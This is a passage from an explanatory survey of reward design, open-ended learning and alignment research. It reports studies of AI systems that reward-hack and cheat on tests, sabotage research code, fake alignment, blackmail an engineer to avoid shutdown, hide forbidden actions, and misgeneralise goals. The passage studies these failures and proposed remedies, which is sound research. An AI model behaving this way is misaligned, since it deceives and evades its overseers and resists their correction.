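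Pantè and colleagues instead use video to choose training tasks. After each round of training, a small model is given recordings of the agents at play, their win rate and the list of earlier tasks, and it recommends what they should practise next. In one StarCraft battle, the agents at first never won, so any rule based only on the win rate would have classed the battle as hopeless. The video showed them gaining a clear advantage in numbers, then losing to the last enemy. The model recommended more practice on that battle, and their win rate rose to about 80 percent. Overall, agents trained on these recommendations did better than agents whose tasks were chosen from numerical scores or by the same model without the videos.

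### Whether models and people agree on what is interesting

By 2026, AI systems had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős and written a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but people had chosen both goals. To choose its own goals in mathematics, a system would need some sense of which theorems matter. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) measured whether language models have this sense.

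The test used Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. Its contributors mark some theorems as main results, curators put some on lists of important theorems, and the community gives some a name. Gangloff asked a language model to rate how significant each theorem was, then compared its ratings with those of a formula fitted to these human choices, which used measurable features such as the length of the proof and the number of subfields it draws on. The figures show how often each method ranked a theorem that people had singled out above one they had not, where guessing would give 50 percent.

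| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the statement | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Formula using statement and proof | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Both together | 81% | 87% | 84% |

The model did well for a 2024 model with no training on these choices. When it was also given the proof, it matched the formula on main results and named theorems and beat it on the lists. Gangloff attributes this to the model having learned the canon, the results that people teach and survey. Different groups also agreed surprisingly closely, since a single set of weights kept 91 to 99 percent of the formula's advantage over guessing. They tended to favour theorems with a short statement and a deep proof that draws on several fields.

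People had already thought all of these theorems worth adding to a library, whereas a machine that generates conjectures will produce far more worthless ones. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also caution that a language model estimates what a person would want to learn next, which may not be what would teach the machine most. In areas that people have never explored, it is unclear whether the model can tell promising directions from unproductive ones.

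### Rewards written by a language model

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) leaves the choice of task to people and generates the reward function. It gives GPT-4 a sentence describing a task for a simulated robot, along with the simulator's source code. GPT-4 writes 16 different reward functions as short programs. The software trains a policy with each one and measures how well the policy does the task. GPT-4 then receives the best program, with a summary of how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions. Each search has five rounds, and the researchers run five searches per task, so each task involves up to 400 reward functions.

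In one task, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target position. The first reward had a term for the object's rotation and a term for the distance between the object and the fingertips. Later versions made the rotation term more sensitive, limited the distance term to between 0 and 1, and subtracted a penalty for spinning too fast.

On 29 tasks with 10 kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards did better than expert-written rewards on 83 percent of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52 percent. Some had little in common with the experts' rewards, and a few tended to go up when the experts' went down. On one group of tasks, the average score was 28.6 percent lower when GPT-4 was given only the final result and not the summary of training. A simulated hand trained with a Eureka reward learned to spin a pen after first practising turning it to random positions. A hand trained directly on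 spinning could not complete a single cycle.

All these searches used a fixed measure of success that people had written beforehand. For the two-handed tasks, it was whether the robot had completed the task. Eureka finds a shaping reward that makes up for how rare success is at first, but it needs the measure to compare candidate rewards and select the best one.

The researchers also replaced the measure with a person, who watched a simulated humanoid learning to run and described in words what to change. GPT-4 used these descriptions to revise the reward. A large majority of the 20 people who compared videos preferred this runner to one trained with the best automatic reward. It was a little slower, but its gait was safer and more stable.

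### Absolute Zero

A system can also set problems for itself if something else can check the answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to act as both a proposer, which invents coding problems, and a solver, which attempts them. Each problem involves a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver may have to work out the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write the program from examples.

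The proposer supplies the program and the input, and the computer runs the program to find the correct output. It rejects programs that crash, that use certain risky packages, or that give different outputs when run twice. The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer receives a reward of 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, unless s is 0, in which case the reward is 0.

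| Attempts solved | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 12.5% (1 of 8) | 0.875 |
| 50% | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues describe this as paying most for tasks of moderate difficulty, but the formula pays more the less often the solver succeeds, right up to the point where it never does. The limited number of attempts is what holds the proposer back. If the solver has a chance p of success and makes n attempts, the proposer's average reward is

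(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

When the solver makes eight attempts at a task, a task it has a 1 percent chance of solving on each attempt gives the proposer an average reward of only 0.07, because all eight attempts usually fail. A task with a 50 percent chance gives about 0.50. The average reward is highest, at 0.65, when the chance is about 26 percent.

The reward does not distinguish difficult problems from ones the solver can only guess at. Suppose a program scrambles a number so thoroughly that the solver cannot follow it, then returns the remainder after division by 4. The solver guesses correctly a quarter of the time, so the proposer gets almost the maximum reward, but the solver may learn nothing. This is another case of the noisy TV problem, although the program contains no randomness.

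In the experiments, the method raised the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in code from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics, although the model practised only on coding problems it had written itself. Its overall average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which had trained on tens of thousands of problems collected by people. Larger models gained more. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, since the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code.

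The researchers also ran the method on Llama 3.1 8B, which occasionally produced worrying chains of reasoning. They called this an "uh-oh moment" and recommended more work on safety. The rewards for proposing and solving tasks depend on programs and answers, so they don't discourage such reasoning.

### Capable agents with nothing to do

Recent models can also find things to do without any reward. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put an ordinary AI coding assistant in control of a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The island had no score or task. Thirteen copies of the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, spent thirty hours there. The island and the session reset every hour, but the agent kept its notes.

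The agents climbed hills, built towers, tried to beat their own height records, and set up cubes as bowling pins. One discovered that throwing the rock hard produces extra cubes, then tested this several times. It spent most of the second half of its run laying out patterns on the ground, including stars and constellations. Another hardly climbed anything and made pictures of butterflies and sailboats.

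Cloos and colleagues then gave the agents four measurable goals, such as building the tallest tower in a fixed time. Agents that had spent thirty hours on the island generally did better than new ones. When the researchers deleted the notes about a technique, the agents got worse at the goal that needed it. The agents improved when the researchers deleted a false belief.

The agents had some direction. In the main runs, a file described the agent as curious, easily bored and keen to explore. Five further runs left out this file and used a shorter prompt, but a program still told the agent to begin, and to continue whenever it stopped. The model's parameters did not change on the island, and whatever the agent learned was stored in its notes. The experiment therefore shows how an already trained model behaves, and the objectives used in that training partly explain what it does.

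### The rule that selects

Every system described here that trains or evolves something has an objective, meaning a quantity that the process increases. Lehman and Stanley, for example, describe novelty search as having "no objective other than continually finding novel behaviors". These objectives provide a rule for choosing what to try or keep, rather than specifying the behaviour that people want.

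| System | What it generates | What selects |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | Robot controllers | Distance from earlier behaviour |
| POET | Obstacle courses | Limits on difficulty, and novelty |
| PAIRED | Environments | The gap between a rival and the learner |
| OMNI | Practice tasks | Learning progress and a model's verdict |
| Eureka | Reward functions | A measure of success at the task |
| Absolute Zero | Coding problems | How often the solver succeeds |

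People wrote all of these rules before the systems started, except for part of OMNI's, which comes from a language model following instructions that people wrote. So these systems do not show that training can work without a score.

They do show that a selection rule need not specify an outcome, which a defender of novelty search would say is the real point. The formula for novelty doesn't include the exit. The software checks whether a robot has reached the exit only to determine when to stop, and the check doesn't affect which networks reproduce. The same formula, with a different measure of distance, also produced robots that walk. Eureka is the exception in the table, because its measure of success specifies the result people want. The other systems show that a machine can learn something nobody has described in advance.

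The designers still had to supply some knowledge of what matters. Lehman and Stanley note that the measure of novelty "must be fitted to the domain", and they compared robots' finishing positions because the aim was to reach a place. When they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, two robots on opposite sides of the maze could count as identical, and novelty search solved the harder maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. With a rough description that divided the maze into just 16 squares, the search still usually succeeded but took about three times as long. It also worked when the description included 200 positions along the robot's route.

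These systems also rely on their environments for guidance. The maze walls limited the new places the robots could reach, and the Python interpreter gives Absolute Zero the right answer to every problem it invents. A system that invented its own essay topics would have no such interpreter, so it would need a teacher, a reward model or a rubric for grading the essays.

A rule that doesn't specify an outcome can still fail as other proxies do. The agent watching the static and the proposer with its guessing game both score well without any learning. These failures may be harder to notice than a boat going in circles, because nobody knows what the system should be doing instead.

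### Keeping people in the selection

A system can generate goals that are novel and learnable but that people don't want. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system exploring all of mathematics or all proteins could end up producing obscure theorems and useless proteins. It could also find things that are dangerous in the wrong hands. They think people would need to understand at least some of the system's output to guide it, and that this gets harder as the output becomes more complex. If observers could no longer understand the output well enough to learn from it, the system would also stop being open-ended for them.

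One proposal is to let people select candidates, as in interactive evolution. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) saves them some effort by having novelty search supply varied candidates, from which a person picks the promising ones. The person shouldn't judge promise by resemblance to the goal, because someone who always picked the robot closest to the exit would end up in the same dead end as the algorithm.

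People are too slow to examine everything, so a second approach is to learn their taste. OMNI gets it from a language model, and Gangloff infers it from what mathematicians have already singled out. Like a reward model, learned taste can be applied to more results than people have time to examine, but it has similar weaknesses. Gangloff acknowledges that agreement within a community may reflect values its members learned together. A system that selects by past taste could also overlook a result that people would value only after seeing it.

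Hughes and colleagues would like open-ended systems to explain their discoveries and point out unexpected ones, so that people's understanding grows along with the system. They also suggest that assistance games might help, if open-ended systems could be steered as easily as a single agent. Nobody yet knows how to direct such a system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended, because directing it strongly towards one goal removes the variety that made it useful.

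Forbidding some things takes less attention than choosing among all the others. Absolute Zero's list of banned packages protects the computer from programs that might damage it, without anyone having to read the programs. But such a list covers only the dangers that someone anticipated, and this one did not prevent the reasoning that alarmed the researchers.

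## The objective used in training and the goals a model acquires

The model that produced the alarming reasoning in Absolute Zero had already been pretrained on human text. The pretraining objective can be written in one line and contains nothing about what people want, yet a language model learns most of what it knows about people during pretraining.

### Predicting the next word

The software splits a text into tokens, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. For a text of n tokens, the loss is

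L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gave to the token xₜ that actually came next.

Suppose a novel contains the sentence "When she told me her dog had died, I said I was sorry." A model that gives "sorry" a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51 on that word, while a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. A model has to learn how people respond to grief to do well on many sentences like this. Similarly, working out what a chess player is trying to do helps a model predict the next move. These aims come from the text, much as what an image classifier learns comes from its labels.

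Minimising the loss also teaches a model to reproduce rudeness in its training data. If nine out of ten replies on a forum are polite, a model that assigns politeness a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.33 on that choice. A model that assigns it a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 0.47, because each rude reply adds much more to its loss. Training therefore favours a model that is rude in one reply out of ten.

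Pretraining alone does not produce an assistant. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) notes that a purely pretrained model asked for the largest island in Indonesia may continue with more trivia questions, as a quiz sheet would, instead of answering. Developers therefore train the model further, first on examples of good conversations, using the same loss, and then with rewards.

The examples often come from another model, called the teacher, and can pass on traits that developers cannot find in them. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had learned from examples but not from rewards. It sometimes confused dates and used blackmail in a contrived test. Filtering out examples with unwanted traits worked surprisingly poorly. For some small sets of requests, deleting the examples did not remove the date confusion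 or the blackmail, but replacing the answers with a different teacher's removed them. The researchers still do not know which features of the examples carry the traits.

### Behaviour cloning and compounding errors

In behaviour cloning, a system learns to predict an expert's actions and then acts on its own predictions. A language model does this with words, and a self-driving car can do it with steering wheel movements. The method needs recordings of the expert but no reward.

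The weakness of imitation learning is that the system's mistakes lead to situations the expert never got into. Suppose a car has learned from careful drivers and has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake at each step. If it always recovered at once, it would be off course for 1 step in 100. But careful drivers never leave the road, so the recordings contain no examples of getting back on it. If the car never recovers, it will be off course for an average of about 0.5 of the first 10 steps and 37 of the first 100. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the gap between the system's performance and the expert's can grow with the square of the number of steps.

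A common remedy is to let the system drive, then ask the expert what she would have done in the situations it reached. This works but takes more of her time. Language models may have an advantage here because people's writing contains many mistakes followed by corrections.

### Byrnes on imitation and reward code

Imitation might make a written goal unnecessary if it can pass on aims that nobody wrote down. Byrnes accepts much of this for current language models, but not for the systems he expects to follow them. He asks where a model's abilities come from and illustrates his answer with made-up numbers for a difficult proof.

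| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After learning from human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After learning from verifiable rewards | 30% |

Pretraining raises the chance of proving a theorem by 47 powers of ten, and the later stages raise it by only about 2.5. Byrnes therefore attributes about 99 percent of a language model's skilled behaviour to imitation. His count measures how much search pretraining saves, but it understates the practical value of the later stages. A model that proves a theorem three times in ten is far more useful than one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

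Byrnes explains the models' good behaviour in the same way. Kindness in ordinary text is seldom the first step of a plot. RLHF cannot distinguish sincere kindness from kindness that will end when an opportunity arises, so it makes both more common. If pretraining leaves 19 sincere patterns of behaviour for every treacherous one, the ratio will still be about 19 to 1 after RLHF. He expects training on task success to make the ratio worse, because it rewards whatever works.

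He also thinks that learned reward models work only because developers optimise against them mildly. The reward model selects among behaviours the language model already has, and the KL penalty keeps the language model close to them. With stronger optimisation, the language model may start printing "bean bean bean", which is harmless because the model has become less capable.

The systems that worry him would learn mainly by reinforcement learning, as he believes human brains do, and would not copy people at all. Such an agent could learn about people without sharing their desires. If it saw a man queueing for ice cream, it would learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but it would join the queue only if it already wanted some. Its own desires would come from its reward function, which programmers would have to write.

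Byrnes thinks a trained classifier of good and bad behaviour would not solve this. The agent's abilities come from reinforcement learning, so mild optimisation would leave it unable to do much, while strong optimisation would teach it to avoid getting caught. He thinks the right reward function would look like readable code. He compares it to the few dozen or few hundred lines that he believes would describe how the human genome produces compassion, though nobody knows what those lines are.

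### Skalse on going beyond human knowledge

Joar Skalse reaches a similar conclusion without any theory of the brain. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, he argues that only reward optimisation, or something very like it, can take a system beyond what people already know how to do. A chess program that imitates strong players might become slightly better than any of them by combining their best play. But a program has to search for winning moves to invent new strategies and completely outclass people. Skalse thinks the reward step in training language models isn't essential, since developers can get similar results from good examples or prompts. He expects it to matter again when systems move past human performance.

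When Skalse was writing, people used language models mainly to automate familiar work. AI systems have since gone beyond that in at least some of mathematics by disproving one of Erdős's conjectures. Leading models now learn first from human text and then from verifiable rewards, so their discoveries fit Skalse's claim, but we cannot tell from them how much each stage contributed. Because these systems can find new things without giving up imitation, a complete return to hand-written rewards looks less likely than Byrnes suggests.

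Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Byrnes mentions as someone who disagrees, commented on Byrnes's post that he expects agents built around reinforcement learning, if they return, will probably use language models as components. RLHF, interpretability and methods for controlling untrusted models could then carry over to them. But Byrnes doubts that language models can become as capable as people in all areas. If they do, he expects it to happen through more reinforcement learning and less imitation, which would bring back the same dangers.

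Some later events support him. The most capable models of 2026 cheat on tests, often deliberately. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and tried to cover up forbidden actions. But we can't tell from such incidents which stage of training was responsible. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considered most models of the time pretty well aligned, but was still very worried about later ones.

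### The right reward and the wrong goal

Byrnes and Skalse focus mostly on what the reward should be, but even a correct reward can produce a model that pursues something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned its reward only by collecting the coin, which is what the researchers wanted it to do. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right.

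The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in other places. It often ran past the coin to the end of the level, still jumping over obstacles and avoiding enemies. It had kept its skills but was using them to reach the wrong place, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Some people might prefer to say that the agent had a habit of going right rather than a goal, but the behaviour is the same under either description.

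An agent that looks for coins and one that runs to the end earn the same reward in every training level, so the reward cannot favour either. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and lies somewhere other than the end in 2 levels out of 100. An agent that runs to the end and misses it both times averages 9.8 points instead of 10, so the reward now favours the agent that looks for coins. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in about 2 percent of the training levels made the failure much less common.

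Researchers use two terms to distinguish the boat's failure from the CoinRun agent's. Outer alignment means that the objective matches what the designers want, and the CoastRunners score did not. Inner alignment means that the goals a model acquires match its objective. The CoinRun agent's goals did not match its reward, although the reward was correct.

Byrnes thinks people exaggerate the importance of inner misalignment for agents that keep learning while they work. If the CoinRun agent kept learning, it would soon learn from the missing rewards to look for the coin. He makes an exception for actions the agent cannot undo, such as changing its own reward function, because a correction would come too late. He makes another for agents that deliberately avoid an experience, as people avoid addictive drugs so that they don't become addicted. Most language models' parameters, however, stop changing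 when training ends, so a wrong goal can last as long as the model is in use.

### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

A flawed reward can also affect behaviour unrelated to it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed such cheating. For example, a program could exit with a code that signalled success before any test had found a fault.

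At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also started to misbehave in other ways. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with people who had harmful plans. When the researchers had it work on the code for their own study, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts. The training rewarded only programming tasks, not these other behaviors. RLHF with ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

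The researchers reduced this effect with a method they call inoculation prompting, in which they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. The same reward for the same cheating had taught the model to behave differently elsewhere. A plausible explanation is that in human writing, people who break rules tend to do other bad things, while people acting with permission do not. The researchers chose tasks that were easy to exploit and taught the model how to exploit them, so the experiment does not show how often such misbehaviour arises in normal training.

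### Training with reasons

Anthropic had already found that Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations: the safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training might have led to it, or the safety training might not have covered such situations, so the model followed habits from pretraining.

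They concluded that the misbehaviour was largely due to the gap between the safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations, and the tests, in which Claude worked as an agent with tools. There, the model seems to have treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. It misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This finding complicates Byrnes's account, because imitation was the source of the bad behaviour in this case.

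The researchers tried to fix the problem by training on about 10,000 examples of similar situations, in which an AI had a tempting but unethical way to reach its goal and did not take it. This helped surprisingly little. They got much better results when the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons. They then tried examples in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice.

| Extra training data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
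|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting temptation, with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| Resisting temptation, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising a user on a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Although the advice data resembled the tests least, it did as well with one twenty-eighth as much data. It also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader audit. Most of the effect depended on one step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

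In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Neither described the test situations, but blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. The loss for such documents is ordinary next-token prediction, so the researchers changed the model's behaviour by changing what it had to predict. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is encouraging, but that reinforcement learning was meant to make the model harmless. Byrnes is concerned about rewards for getting things done, and the researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

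### How far alignment training carries over

Seven months after that study, Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His account can be reconciled with that of Kutasov and colleagues, also at Anthropic, who tried many kinds of data before they found some that generalized well, and who also report failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on situations like those in the tests, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in those tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

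Other developers' results are also mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes experiments that trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before the later stages of training. The documents about bad behavior made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason. The choice of documents made little difference in realistic tests of conversations and agents. OpenAI calls these early negative results and thinks other versions might work better.

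Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report more success. They had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But people already knew how to measure all ten problems. The blackmail appeared in a setting that the safety training had not covered, and developers cannot test a remedy for a problem they have not noticed.

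### Recovering the objective in words

One way to notice such problems is to work out what a training process has been rewarding. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents a method for this called Obj-Disco, which requires the reward for each answer and copies of the model saved at several points during training. It produces a short list of weighted objectives, written in plain language, that together approximate the reward.

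The software builds the list one objective at a time:

1. It finds requests for which the current list predicts the rewards badly.
2. A language model reads the answers that successive copies gave to those requests, and suggests what has been changing.
3. The software selects the suggestion that most reduces the prediction error.
4. Several other language models score answers using only the wording of the suggestion. The software keeps it if their scores agree with the original ones and the average score follows a regular trend during training.

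Suppose the list so far contains only "gives specific advice". Two answers about tax evasion are equally specific, so the list predicts a reward of 0.6 for both. If the actual reward was 0.8 for the answer that explains how to do it and 0.4 for the one that warns against it, the list is missing something that affects the reward. The software then examines requests of this kind more closely.

The researchers test a list by training a new model on it and measuring how much of the original reward that model earns. If the original model averages 0.80 and the new one 0.76, the fit is 95 percent. Obj-Disco consistently achieved more than 90 percent, both with rewards the researchers had constructed and with publicly available reward models.

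A list of objectives can fit well and still miss something important. When the researchers examined a public reward model meant to encourage helpfulness, one list gave a weight of 0.35 to specific, clear advice, 0.27 to longer answers, and 0.08 to being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts. A list without the last item might fit almost as well, so the researchers also counted how often, over 34 trials, each method found an objective that a language model judged misaligned.

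| Method | Trials that found a misaligned objective |
|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | 58.8% |
| Choosing from 15 objectives written in advance | 44.1% |
| Choosing from 3 objectives written in advance | 23.5% |
| Proposing many objectives at once, then filtering | 20.6% |
| Asking a language model once | 0% |

Obj-Disco did best but still found nothing misaligned in about two out of five trials. Having the full series of saved copies of the model seems to help, since it found the problem in three of four trials with the whole series but in only one of four with just the first and last versions.

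People found Obj-Disco's results only moderately informative. When shown examples that Obj-Disco had chosen to illustrate an objective, they picked the right description from four options 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 25.5 percent for randomly chosen examples. When asked in another test which of four models behaved most like the original, they chose the one trained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6 percent of the time, more often than any other.

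The method requires a lot of computation and relies on language models as judges, so it may miss whatever they misjudge. It also describes what the reward favoured during training, and the model may have acquired a different goal. In CoinRun, "collect the coin" and "reach the end of the level" would have fitted the training record equally well.
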